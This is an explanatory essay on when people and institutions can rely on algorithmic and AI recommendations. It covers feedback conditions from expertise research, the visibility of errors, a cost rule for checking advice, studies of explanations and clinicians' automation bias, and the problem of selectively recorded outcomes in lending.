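# When to rely on algorithmic decisions: visible mistakes and fast, reliable feedback

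## What it means to rely on an algorithm, and where the feedback conditions come from

An algorithmic recommendation is the output of a rule, a statistical model or an AI system that a person or institution may follow in making a decision. A credit score, for example, comes from a model that compares an applicant's borrowing and payment history with those of past borrowers and produces a number representing the likelihood of repayment. Doctors, judges, recruiters and programmers also receive algorithmic recommendations, as does anyone who asks a chatbot about a rash. As a first approximation, it is reasonable to rely on these recommendations where people can see the mistakes, and where feedback comes quickly, measures the right thing and leads to a correction. Many of these conditions come from psychologists who studied when to believe human experts.

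A loan officer who refuses an application because of its low credit score relies on the score, whatever she thinks of it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments on people who decide with AI advice, distinguishes trust from reliance because trust is a subjective attitude, while reliance is behaviour that an observer can record. Either can occur without the other. The officer may distrust the score but follow it because bank policy leaves her little choice. She may also trust it because it usually matches her own judgement, without ever having checked it. A staff survey that shows high trust in a tool is therefore poor evidence that the staff use it well.

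The score is advice as long as the officer can set it aside. If the bank's software instead approves everyone above a cutoff and refuses everyone below it, the bank has moved to full automation. The managers who chose the cutoff are then the ones relying on the score, and that one choice settles thousands of applications. An officer can catch an odd case before the bank lends the money, whereas managers mostly see totals but can change the rule. Many arrangements fall in between, and an officer who must write a page of justification for every override works under something close to full automation.

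### When judgment and advice differ

Suppose the officer writes down her own verdict before she sees the score. If the score agrees with her verdict, an observer can't tell from her final decision whether she followed the score or kept to her own view. If the two differ, there are four possible outcomes. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) takes the names used below from earlier work by Schemmer and colleagues.

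| | She keeps her verdict | She switches to the advice |
|---|---|---|
| She was right, the advice was wrong | Correct self-reliance | Over-reliance |
| She was wrong, the advice was right | Incorrect self-reliance | Correct reliance on the AI |

Appropriate reliance means following the advice when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Researchers measure it with two rates, both of which equal 1 for a perfect user. The first is how often a person switches to the advice when their initial decision was wrong and the advice was right. The second is how often a person keeps their initial decision when it was right and the advice was wrong.

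A hypothetical month at the bank shows why two rates are necessary. The officer handles 300 applications and disagrees with the score on 50. The score is right in 40 of those and she is right in 10. She switches to the score's verdict in 30 of the 40 and keeps her own in 4 of the 10, so her rates are 0.75 and 0.4. Compared with her unaided verdicts, she gains 30 correct decisions and loses 6, a net gain of 24. The bank would have done better if she had followed the score every time, which would have gained 40 and lost 10, a net gain of 30. Raees and Papangelis would still not call always following the score appropriate reliance, because a person who accepts everything is merely complying and cannot tell good advice from bad.

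Justifying the officer's handling of each case is therefore different from justifying the bank's policy of having her follow the score. The policy can be sound even if the officer cannot tell when the score is wrong, as long as somebody knows how often it is wrong and that error rate is tolerable. Besides any errors among the 50 disagreements, some of the 250 decisions on which she and the score agreed will also be mistakes, and nothing about them will have prompted a second look.

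The four outcomes are easiest to observe in a laboratory. Von Felten and colleagues had 46 online participants decide from ten symptoms whether fictitious patients had a cold, influenza or dengue, then showed them a screening tool's advice and let them revise. Participants found it harder to judge when to rely on the tool if the researchers had trained it on data with too many dengue cases. The sample is small and the patients were synthetic, but the design is typical. Of the 22 studies Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used a procedure with several steps and 20 tested novices. A working loan officer generally sees the score along with the file, so there is no initial decision to compare with the final one. Experimenters also know the right diagnosis from the start, whereas a bank has to wait to find out who repays, and without that information nobody can tell which of the four outcomes a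 decision led to.

### Why some experts learn from experience

Psychologists had already met this problem in human experts. By the early 1990s, research on judgment had produced much evidence that experts make biased, flawed decisions, while cognitive scientists described experts as superior to novices in nearly every respect. Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, argued that both groups were right about the experts they had studied. Judgment researchers had mostly studied professionals who judge human behaviour, such as clinical psychologists, while cognitive scientists had studied people whose subject matter is stable, such as physicists. In his theory, competence depends on knowledge, psychological traits, cognitive skills, decision strategies and a task with suitable characteristics. He thought that his colleagues had neglected the task.

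Shanteau sorted occupations accordingly, and *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein (2009), repeats his lists. He found expertise in livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, soil judges, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, grain inspectors, photo interpreters and insurance analysts. He found poor performance, despite long experience, in stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts. The first group's tasks tended to have predictable outcomes, many chances to gain experience, good feedback and static material.

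These features tend to occur together, which limits what the lists can prove. Grain does not change because an inspector has graded it, and the inspector can test the sample and will see a similar one next week. Comparing occupations cannot show how much of the inspector's skill comes from the feedback and how much comes from working with material that grading doesn't change. The lists do establish that years in a job don't guarantee skill.

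Nurses, physicians and auditors appear on both lists. Kahneman and Klein call this uneven skill fractionated expertise and think it is the rule among professionals. An auditor may be excellent with accounts receivable and much weaker at detecting fraud. Weather forecasters predict temperature and rain better than they predict hail. We therefore have to judge the reliability of doctors, and of medical AI, task by task.

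Feedback can also be plentiful but misleading. The psychologist Robin Hogarth illustrated this with a story from the medical writer Lewis Thomas about a physician in a New York hospital in the early twentieth century, who was famous for diagnosing typhoid in its first stages. The physician felt each patient's tongue and predicted the disease. His predictions always came true because he was spreading the infection with his unwashed hands. Hogarth called this a wicked learning environment, one in which feedback is poor, misleading or missing. In a kind environment, feedback is accurate and plentiful, and it links judgments to their outcomes.

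Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015), in *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*, made the distinction more exact by separating the setting in which people learn from the setting in which they apply what they have learned, and asking whether the information in the two matches. For example, a personnel manager who uses a test to pick job candidates is in a kind environment if the test scores and job performance he has seen are like those he will see now. The environment can be kind even if the test predicts performance only loosely, as long as the errors are random.

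The learning environment becomes wicked when the mismatch is systematic. For example, the manager never sees how low scorers would have performed, because he did not hire them. Or the local university may lower its admission standards, the best candidates stop applying, and he does not notice. The people he hires may also do well because they get excellent mentors, which confirms his opinion of the test. In the extreme case, he judges candidates by their looks, which have nothing to do with the work.

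Random error in the past record tends to average out as cases accumulate, but Hogarth and colleagues point out that larger samples might not help with a systematic mismatch. They might not help a statistical model fitted to the manager's files either, because the files would have the same gaps no matter how many years they covered.

Kahneman and Klein approached expertise from opposite sides. Kahneman was known for his experiments on faulty intuition. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, he had assessed candidates for officer training. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments had negligible validity, but he remained just as confident that he understood each new candidate. Klein had studied firefighting commanders, who usually considered only one plan and usually needed no other. The two men spent several years trying to identify where they disagreed and found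 little disagreement.

Kahneman and Klein agreed on two requirements for skilled intuition. First, the environment must have high validity, meaning stable relationships between objectively identifiable cues and the events that follow. For example, a burning building that is about to collapse very likely gives early signs. Second, the person must have had an adequate opportunity to learn those relationships, through prolonged practice and feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal". In their handbook chapter *Expertise in Decision Making*, Larrick and Feiler also require immediate and accurate feedback, and add that experience can provide it only if the task is predictable.

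Fast feedback does little good on its own. Stock traders can see within minutes whether a price rose, and can do this thousands of times. But Kahneman and Klein argue that traders learn nothing from this about which stock to buy, because the price would already reflect any valid public information. Traders who get lucky just become overconfident. A high-validity game can still be uncertain. Poker counts as one because better players reliably find better bets, even though they still lose many hands.

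Slow feedback causes a different problem, which is overconfidence. Finance professionals, psychotherapists and intelligence analysts get ample feedback on some short-term judgments, but feedback on their long-term failures is late, rare and ambiguous. The confidence they earn on short-term judgments carries over to long-term ones. Kahneman and Klein conclude that a person's certainty is an unreliable guide, and that anyone assessing a judgment should look at the environment and at the person's history of learning in it.

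### From human skill to algorithms

These findings do not carry over to algorithms unchanged. A loan officer learns from cases she remembers, so if a borrower defaults three years after her decision, she will struggle to connect the two. The developers of a credit model don't have this problem, because they can fit the model to old loans. Kahneman and Klein therefore list five separate conditions for building and using an algorithm, which they call stringent. The bank example can illustrate each one.

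1. *Confidence that the list of variables is adequate.* Payment history and monthly income may suffice for salaried borrowers and mislead about a farmer who gets paid once a year.
2. *A reliable and measurable criterion.* The bank needs a fixed definition of failure, such as ninety days without a payment, and must record it the same way every time.
3. *A body of similar cases.* Thousands of past car loans say little about loans to new restaurants.
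4. *A ratio of benefits to costs that warrants the investment.* A lender with fifty applications a year may do better to read them carefully.
5. *A low likelihood that changing conditions will make the algorithm obsolete.* A model fitted in years of full employment may go wrong in a recession.

This list does not include fast feedback. A person needs fast feedback to acquire a skill, whereas an algorithm may be sound at launch without it. But a further requirement is that algorithms which replace human judgment stay under human supervision, with continuous monitoring of their performance and of changes in the environment. Slow feedback hampers this monitoring because it delays the discovery that conditions have changed. Kahneman and Klein warn that supervision is hard to keep up anyway, because operators become passive and less vigilant when an algorithm is in charge, a tendency known as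 automation bias.

A formula may still work in a setting where human intuition fails. Kahneman and Klein favour algorithms for personal loans because defaults are rare and hard to predict, and a rule that uses weak cues consistently has an advantage over people in such cases. The requirements for trusting an expert's intuition can therefore help us identify conditions for relying on algorithms, but we cannot apply them unchanged.

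An early checklist for software came from Tim O'Reilly, a technology publisher. O'Reilly (2016), in *The great question of the 21st century*, begins with a remark by John Mattison, chief medical information officer of the health provider Kaiser Permanente, that the great question would be "Whose black box do you trust?" A black box is a system whose inputs and outputs people know while the process between them stays hidden. O'Reilly proposed to judge such systems by four tests:

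- The creators have made clear what outcome they seek, and outsiders can verify it.
- Success is measurable.
- The goals of the creators agree with those of the people who use the algorithm.
- The algorithm leads both groups to better decisions in the longer term.

An aircraft autopilot does well on the first two. Its purpose is plain, its sensors continuously measure altitude, speed and position, and after a failure the US National Transportation Safety Board investigates the causes. Government regulation, which O'Reilly also treats as a kind of algorithm, usually does badly because few rules provide for measuring their effect, and any measurement that does happen comes years later.

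The essay offers examples and no systematic evidence, but its last two tests raise a problem that the research on expertise hardly addresses. Feedback shows whether an algorithm achieves a goal, but people have to settle separately whether the goal is a good one and whose goal it is. For example, an airline may set its systems to save fuel when passengers would rather save time. With excellent feedback on fuel use, it could get better at saving fuel every year without giving passengers what they want.

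Boing Boing's *Rules for trusting "black boxes" in algorithmic control systems*, a reply published the same month, accepted the framework but found it incomplete. Two of its objections concerned secrecy and biased training data. The third was that measuring success is not enough, because somebody must also use the errors to correct the model. In the article's example, Amazon tries out predicted ways of selling more and uses the failures to revise the predictions. The article says that makers of automated hiring systems, by contrast, do not track whether rejected applicants become excellent employees elsewhere, or whether recommended ones steal from the company. It gives no evidence for this claim about the whole industry, but it is right to distinguish measuring errors from correcting them, since a firm can publish an error rate every quarter and never change anything in response.

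### Four conditions, three recipients

Put together, this work yields four conditions for relying on an algorithmic recommendation.

- **Mistakes are observable.** Someone who is able to report or correct an error can recognise it, before or after the decision takes effect.
- **Feedback is fast.** Little time passes between the decision and the news of what the right answer was or what happened.
- **Feedback is reliable.** It measures the outcome that matters, and it does so on cases that represent all the decisions.
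- **Feedback is actionable.** It reaches someone with the authority and the means to change the decision, the algorithm or the way people use it.

Any of the four conditions can fail while the others hold. The typhoid doctor had plenty of feedback, but it was misleading. A bank may have accurate records of defaults that arrive too late to prevent a bad year of lending. The validity of the environment is not one of the four because people can see its effect when the conditions hold. Low validity limits the accuracy of any recommendation, human or algorithmic, but people can then see the high error rate and decide whether to accept it. Without good feedback, they may not find out that the task was close to impossible.

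It also matters who receives the feedback. At the bank, this could be the officer who uses the score, the bank itself, or the firm that developed the score. The officer may never learn what happened to a loan, because repayments go to another department. The bank counts its defaults and can move the cutoff, but it cannot change a formula it licenses from the developer. The developer can change the formula, but learns of defaults only if the bank or a credit bureau reports them. The necessary information may therefore exist but go unused because the party that has it cannot act on it.

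Other systems distribute feedback differently. O'Reilly explains that search engines log whether a person who clicks on a result comes straight back, which suggests that the page was not useful. The developer gets an enormous number of these signals within seconds, but a person who stays on a well-written page that is false gets no signal that anything is wrong. The engineer Sebastian Thrun told a conference that O'Reilly hosted that when one self-driving car makes a mistake, every other car can receive information about the mistake and how to avoid it. This gives the developer rapid correction but doesn't help the passenger tell when to take the wheel. In aviation, the pilot's instruments register a deviation at once, while an accident investigation takes far longer but can uncover causes that no cockpit display would show.

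So a judgment about whether to rely on an algorithm has to specify who is relying on it. Low default rates may well justify the bank in using the score, but they do not show that the officer knows when to overrule it. She handles 300 files a month and never hears what happened to any of them, so she has no way to learn. For her to learn, the bank would have to record her overrides, track the loans she granted against the score, and tell her how they turned out.

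## Can anyone see when a recommendation is wrong?

Assessing a proposed use starts with writing down what would count as a mistake. Suppose a bank's credit model gives an applicant a 5 per cent chance of default, and she defaults. The model has not necessarily erred, because about 5 in every 100 such applicants should default. If 12 in every 100 defaulted, that would be a mistake. The bank may also want to count refusals of people who would have repaid, and a regulator may want to know whether the model underrates one group of borrowers. These mistakes require different evidence, and if the bank does not choose among them beforehand, it can usually find some measure on which its model does well.

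The assessor then asks who could recognise each mistake, and when. There are four grades of observability.

1. *Checkable before acting.* A route planner proposes a train journey with a six-minute change, and the traveller can look up both trains in the timetable before she buys a ticket. A programmer can likewise run tests on AI-written code before using it.
2. *Visible in the single case afterwards.* In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, had about 25 minutes before a missile could strike, after which everyone would have known whether the alarm was true. He had to decide sooner, and after five minutes he judged it false, partly because a real first strike would hardly consist of five missiles. Sunlight reflected off the tops of clouds had set off the system.
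3. *Visible only in totals.* No single default shows that the credit model is wrong, but a count of several thousand loans can.
4. *Never visible.* A hiring system rejects someone who would have been excellent at the job, and the employer never finds out.

How visible a mistake is depends on who is looking and how much time they have. *Spotting When Algorithms Are Wrong* (Buijsman and Veluwenkamp, 2022) uses the example of HireVue, whose software scores recorded job interviews. A recruiter could watch the recording and judge the score for herself, but she usually has too little time. In practice she is what the paper calls epistemically dependent on the system, meaning that she can't easily verify its outputs independently.

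People can also act on a mistake even though they have information that could, in principle, reveal it beforehand. In 1988, the crew of the warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed 290 people. Their identification system had first classed the plane as civilian, but the operator then forgot to reset the system's range, and it picked up a stationary aircraft at an Iranian base. The ship had a log of commercial flights on board, but its sharp turns scattered the papers, and the area's four time zones confused the operator checking the schedule. Another screen showed that the plane was climbing, which an attacker would not do, but that screen was far from the one where the crew followed the flight path.

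### Errors that only one side can see

Most algorithms can err in two directions, and people rarely see both equally well. Suppose a clinic photographs 1,000 moles, of which 20 are melanomas, and a program flags 100 moles for biopsy. Fifteen of the flagged moles are melanomas, so within days the laboratory reports 85 false alarms. The five patients whose melanomas the program missed go home. If one of them falls ill a year later, another hospital may well treat him, and the clinic may not learn of the error.

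The staff complain about needless biopsies, so the clinic raises the threshold until the program flags only 40 moles, 10 of them melanomas. False alarms fall from 85 to 30, and everyone at the clinic thinks the program has improved, but missed melanomas rise from 5 to 10.

In lending and hiring the imbalance is reversed, since a bank sees which loans fail but not which of the applicants it refused would have repaid. In either case, people notice the kind of error that leads someone to look again, so anyone who adjusts a system in response to complaints will tend to replace visible errors with ones that people don't notice.

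Sometimes the person affected by a decision can see an error that the operator cannot. In 2013 the Dutch tax agency added an algorithm to its checks on benefit claims. It gave each application a risk score and labelled some as potentially fraudulent. An official made the final decision on whether to investigate, but management deliberately gave him as little information as possible, so he saw only whether the system had flagged the application as suspicious. He could look up the details only after opening an investigation. At that stage, colleagues tended to read the file very critically, and small errors could lead to penalties.

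Buijsman and Veluwenkamp think it plausible that many of the wrongly suspected parents had evidence at home that would have cleared them, such as a confirmation from the childcare provider or proof of their address. The procedure gave them no opportunity to submit it at that stage. A parent with such evidence knew that her own case was a mistake, but she could not know that the algorithm was wrongly flagging many people with dual nationality, because that only becomes apparent when someone compares thousands of files. To find both individual mistakes and patterns of error, an institution has to hear from the people affected and compare its decisions across many cases.

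### When a check is worth its cost

Being able to check a recommendation does not mean that one always should. Let *p* be the chance that the recommendation is wrong, *d* the chance that a check reveals the error, *L* the loss if the error goes through, and *c* the cost of the check. Without a check, the expected loss is *p* × *L*. With a check, only the errors that slip past it do harm, so the expected loss falls to *p* × (1 − *d*) × *L*, but the check itself costs *c*. Subtracting one from the other gives the rule: check when

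*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*.

Suppose a firm uses software to read the amounts on suppliers' invoices. The software misreads 5 per cent of them, and a clerk who checks the readings against the originals catches four out of five misreadings. If a misreading costs the firm 500 euros, a check is worth up to 0.05 × 0.8 × 500 = 20 euros; if it costs 100 euros, a check is worth up to 4 euros. If each check takes 10 euros' worth of the clerk's time, the clerk should check the invoices where a misreading would cost 500 euros but not those where it would cost 100.

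The four grades affect the value of a check through *d*. If the reviewer could not recognise an error, *d* is close to zero and the check is worth almost nothing, however large the loss. The Dutch official was in this position, having to decide with nothing to go on. Adding a second reviewer who sees the same label would not help, so high stakes are then a reason to give the reviewer better information, or not to use the recommendation at all.

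A check can also introduce errors. Suppose the clerk wrongly "corrects" 2 per cent of the readings that were right, and each of these errors also loses 500 euros. That costs an average of 0.95 × 0.02 × 500 = 9.50 euros per invoice, which reduces the maximum value of the check from 20 euros to 10.50 euros.

The value of *p* should be the chance of error in the case at hand, which may differ a lot from the average. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp want designers to build in two kinds of warning, which epistemologists call defeaters. A rebutting defeater is independent evidence that the output is false, such as the flight log aboard the Vincennes. An undercutting defeater, such as a message that the operator had not reset the range, is a reason to doubt the system in this instance but doesn't show whether the output is false.

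The paper uses an existing measure of how strongly an output supports a conclusion. The measure is the logarithm of the chance of getting that output if the conclusion is true divided by the chance of getting it if the conclusion is false. An undercutting defeater lowers this ratio. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fraud algorithm generally flags 60 per cent of fraudulent claims and 6 per cent of honest ones, a ratio of 10. Among dual nationals, it flags the same share of fraudulent claims but 30 per cent of honest ones, a ratio of 2. If a tenth of the claims in each group are fraudulent, a flag is wrong 82 per cent of the time for dual nationals, compared with 47 per cent for other applicants. An official told this would still not know whether a particular applicant is honest, but he would have good reason to check the claim before acting.

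Warnings take time to read and can distract, so a designer has to decide how strong a warning must be before the user sees it. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp suggest that this threshold probably varies with the stakes, since people want more certainty before a missile strike than before rejecting a job candidate, but they don't say where to set it. The rule for checking partly answers this. For the 100-euro invoices, a warning that raises *p* from 0.05 to 0.25 increases the value of a check from 4 euros to 20, which is enough to justify the clerk's time.

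### Do explanations make errors visible?

Many developers attach an explanation to each recommendation, hoping it will help users notice when the recommendation is wrong. Under the rule above, an explanation is useful if it raises *d* or lowers *c*. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that few explanations do either. According to the paper, an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets the user verify the answer, and a faithful account of how the AI reached the answer usually doesn't let them do so.

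Their clearest example is a maze, where the AI says whether any path leads from the entrance to the exit. Someone who gets only a yes or no has to trust it blindly or solve the maze herself, in which case the advice has saved her no work. If the AI also highlights a path, she can trace it in seconds, and if it runs through a wall, she knows to work on that maze herself. Computer scientists know other problems where checking an answer is much easier than finding one, such as colouring the points of a network with three colours so that no two connected points match. Finding a colouring can take an exponential search, while checking one takes a single pass over the connections. However, a highlighted path that runs through a wall does not prove that no other path exists, so the AI's "yes" could still be right.

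With checks like these, a person and an AI together can do better than either alone, which researchers call complementary performance. This can happen even if the AI is less accurate on average than the person, because the person keeps its right answers and discards the wrong ones.

Most explanations that researchers have tested don't let people check whether a recommendation is right. They list the factors that weighed most in a prediction, or highlight the words that led a program to label a review fake. A defendant's age and number of prior arrests may well have driven a prediction that he will reoffend, but knowing this doesn't tell the judge whether he will. Fok and Weld sorted 29 experimental tasks from earlier studies by whether the explanation let people verify the AI's answer. It did in five, including maze solving and trivia questions, and in all five the person and the AI together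 did better than either alone. In 21 of the other 24, they did not. In the remaining three they did, but they also did when people saw only the AI's answers and its confidence.

The pattern is striking, but it includes only five positive cases, and Fok and Weld did the sorting themselves after the results were known. The tasks also differ in more than verifiability. No explanation can let someone verify today whether a defendant will reoffend next year, so some of the 24 failures come from tasks where no explanation could have succeeded. Fok and Weld acknowledge this, and they limit their claim to people deciding individual cases. A developer looking for faults in a model may still learn a lot from seeing which factors it uses.

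Buijsman and Veluwenkamp agree that understanding a system differs from being able to check it. Someone can fully understand a program that decides by flipping a coin and still not know whether its answer is right. But they expect more from explanations of the process than Fok and Weld do. If a program labels a video "cat" and a map of the influential pixels shows that the label was based mostly on grass, the viewer has reason to doubt it. Fok and Weld grant that this can happen in the best case, but think that people often explain such oddities away. The disagreement is therefore largely about how users respond to signs of a mistake, which an experiment can test.

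Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, ran an experiment on multi-modal AI, which combines several kinds of input. They showed 240 people in Germany and Austria real used-car listings with photographs, specifications and an asking price, and asked whether each price was reasonable or too high. Three automotive experts had determined the correct answers. Each participant judged 16 cars with advice from OpenAI's GPT-5.1, and the researchers chose the listings so that the advice was right 75 per cent of the time. They divided the participants into four groups of 60, and each group saw a different amount of detail.

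| What the group saw | Followed right advice | Overrode wrong advice | Final decisions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict only | 68% | 44% | 62% |
| Plus separate verdicts from photographs and specifications | 72% | 36% | 63% |
| Overall verdict with an explanation | 72% | 40% | 64% |
| All verdicts, each with an explanation | 77% | 35% | 67% |

As the display became richer, participants became more willing to agree with the AI, which raised their accuracy from 62 to 67 per cent. But those with the fullest display overrode wrong advice less often than those who saw only a verdict. Participants would have got 75 per cent right if they had followed the AI every time, more than any of the four groups managed.

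*AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) explains how people's decisions can become more accurate even if they get no better at telling good advice from bad. If an AI is right 70 per cent of the time, a person who always follows it is right 70 per cent of the time, and one who always does the opposite is right 30 per cent of the time. If the AI's accuracy is *q*, and someone follows a randomly chosen share *A* of its advice and does the opposite of the rest, she is right in *A* × *q* + (1 − *A*) × (1 − *q*) of cases. When *q* is above one half, following more of the advice therefore makes her more accurate.

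The formula shows that nearly all of the gain in the car experiment came from participants following more of the advice. Those who saw only a verdict followed 65 per cent of it, and following that share at random would have made them right 57 per cent of the time. Those with the fullest display followed 74 per cent, which at random would have made them right 62 per cent of the time. Both groups did between 4 and 5 points better than random, so they had some ability to tell right advice from wrong, but the extra detail barely improved it.

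Mishra and colleagues also found that participants followed the AI's advice more often when they were shown that its verdicts from the photographs and the specifications agreed. They followed right advice 80 per cent of the time, up from 71, and overrode wrong advice 25 per cent of the time, down from 37.5. The researchers had made the AI right equally often whether or not the two verdicts agreed, so agreement was no evidence that the advice was right. Both verdicts also came from the same model and could share its errors. Showing participants that the verdicts conflicted changed nothing, though Buijsman and Veluwenkamp would presumably want users to treat such a conflict as a warning.

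These results are limited because the participants were ordinary car buyers who never learned which of their answers were right, so they could not learn what a conflict meant. Explanations on their own raised accuracy slightly, with no detectable loss in overriding. Still, neither the extra verdicts nor the explanations gave participants new evidence about the car, and the outcome is what Fok and Weld would predict.

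An experiment with specialists is harder to fit into their account. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each, with scans and a short history. Those who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those without AI, and 7.2 points more often than those who saw its diagnosis with little or no explanation. A radiologist can compare each step with the scan, so perhaps this explanation did let her verify the answer. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that explaining the reasoning helps physicians find and correct the model's errors.

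Their figures on wrong diagnoses give only weak support for this. The radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis 30 per cent of the time when they saw the steps, and between 25 and 31 per cent of the time when they saw the bare diagnosis. The model was also right more often when it wrote out its steps, in 80 per cent of cases against 75. The advantage of seeing the steps remained after a statistical adjustment for this difference, but it was no longer significant when the researchers kept only the cases that the model got right in every format or wrong in every format. The radiologists followed wrong advice most often when the model listed five possible diagnoses, a format that resembles good clinical practice. They followed the list's top suggestion in 63 to 80 per cent of the cases where it was wrong.

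### Clinicians with wrong advice

Other researchers have planted the errors themselves. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, reports a randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All of them had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half of the physicians got unmodified recommendations. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. About 70 per cent of the participants consulted the AI, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

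Graders scored the answers without knowing which group each physician was in. The average score was 84.9 per cent with error-free advice and 73.3 per cent with the planted errors. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7) across all six cases. If the whole difference arose in the three altered cases, it would average about 28 points in those cases.

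The comparison group had good advice and no group worked without AI, so some of the 14 points may come from the physicians' lack of good advice rather than from harm done by the errors. A much-cited study of mammograms by Dratsch and colleagues, which the review *Augmentation or erosion* describes, has the same limitation. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced readers the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent, so experience helped, but over half of their ratings were still incorrect when the suggestion was wrong.

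Doctors sometimes make the same mistake as an AI without seeing its suggestion, so measuring how often wrong suggestions mislead them requires a comparison with doctors working unaided. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) reports such a comparison. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients while an AI assistant listened. The assistant generated suggestions in every consultation but showed them to the doctor in only some. When the suggestion was wrong, the doctor's leading diagnosis matched it 55.8 per cent of the time if the doctor could see it and 38.8 per cent of the time if not.

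A good part of the apparent deference may therefore come from cases that are hard for both doctors and the AI. The remaining 17-point gap is the better estimate of the AI's influence, but with so few doctors it could be due to chance (*P* = .09). With the assistant, doctors included the right diagnosis among their top three in 74.6 per cent of cases, against 62.3 per cent without it. One author works for the company that makes the assistant.

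Some clinicians follow wrong recommendations less often. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study mostly of nurses, reports that participants accepted half of the incorrect recommendations, even though they trusted these less on average than the correct ones. The paper contrasts this with a study of 223 dermatologists, who relied little on AI advice and relied more on correct advice than on incorrect advice. The scoping review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* includes thirteen studies that looked at correct and incorrect advice separately. In these studies, incorrect advice often lowered diagnostic performance, and experts were less susceptible to it. The harm is fairly well established, though its size varies with the task and with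 how much the clinician could have worked out alone.

A signal about the individual case may reduce automation bias. In the trial *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians diagnosed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light based on the average rating from three language models of different families. They scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The light can give physicians a reason to doubt a recommendation without pointing to another diagnosis, and they seem to have used it, although the trial cannot separate its effect from that of the benchmark figure. Planted errors may also be unusually easy for other models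 to spot, because the three rating models may share the mistakes that ChatGPT makes unprompted.

Clinicians can at least draw on medical knowledge when they read the text. A reader who asks because she does not know the answer lacks the knowledge to find an error in it, and can mostly judge only how it is written. This works fairly well with human authors, because it is hard to write three orderly paragraphs with the right terms and a plausible dose without knowing the subject. A language model can write that way whether it is right or wrong. A polished answer is then about as likely when the content is false as when it is true, so the ratio used earlier is close to 1 and the polish is not evidence either way.

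NEJM Clinician calls this a "fluency trap". It could plausibly explain why clinicians accept wrong advice from language models, but *Augmentation or erosion* notes that the studies it identified had not tested this explanation directly. The mammogram readers were misled by a suggested category, without any fluent text. A direct test would give readers the same wrong answer in polished and in clumsy prose and compare how often they accept it.

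It helps if the reader can check part of the answer without knowing the rest. Fok and Weld mention factual questions where the AI shows the passage from a trusted source that contains the answer. Someone who asks a chatbot whether two medicines are safe together can compare its answer with the leaflet in the box, a check that takes a minute and has a high *d*. Someone who asks what is causing her rash has nothing similar to check the answer against. If she follows bad advice and the rash clears up anyway, as many do, she will think the advice was good.

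## Do the recorded outcomes show the real error rate?

An institution can record thousands of outcomes and still not know how often its algorithm is wrong. Its records may leave out everyone it turned down, or measure something only loosely related to what matters. People who act on the algorithm's predictions may also change the outcomes being recorded.

### The missing outcomes of refused applicants

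Suppose a lender's algorithm considers 1,000 applicants, approves 600 and refuses 400. Thirty of the 600 default, so the lender can truthfully report that 95 per cent of its approvals were correct. But the lender doesn't know how many of the other 400 would have defaulted. The algorithm was right about 970 of the 1,000 applicants (97 per cent) if all of them would have, and only 570 (57 per cent) if none would have. The lender's records can't show where in that range the true figure lies.

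Machine-learning researchers call a recorded outcome a label, and they call labels selective when an earlier decision determines which outcomes are recorded. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, point out that this is a problem for regulators, because the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy. A lender that documents its 95 per cent accuracy has measured it only on the people it lent to.

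The range from 57 to 97 per cent is a bound, which is easy to calculate and requires no assumptions about the missing outcomes. Bounds can sometimes settle a question. Liu and colleagues show that the available data can be enough to prove that an algorithm does not strike the best possible balance between accuracy and equal approval rates for two groups. In that case, they can construct an alternative that is more accurate for both groups and keeps approval rates at least as equal, whatever the missing outcomes are. But the lender's 40-point range is too wide to tell a good algorithm from a poor one.

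The lender can narrow the range by lending to some refused applicants at random. If it lends to 20 of the 400 and 16 repay, it can estimate that 80 per cent of its refusals were mistaken. If that share holds for all 400, the algorithm was right about 80 refusals as well as the 570 good approvals, so its accuracy is about 65 per cent. Because 20 loans are a small sample, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of mistaken refusals runs from roughly 56 to 94 per cent. That puts the accuracy between about 59 and 75 per cent, a much narrower range than 57 to 97.

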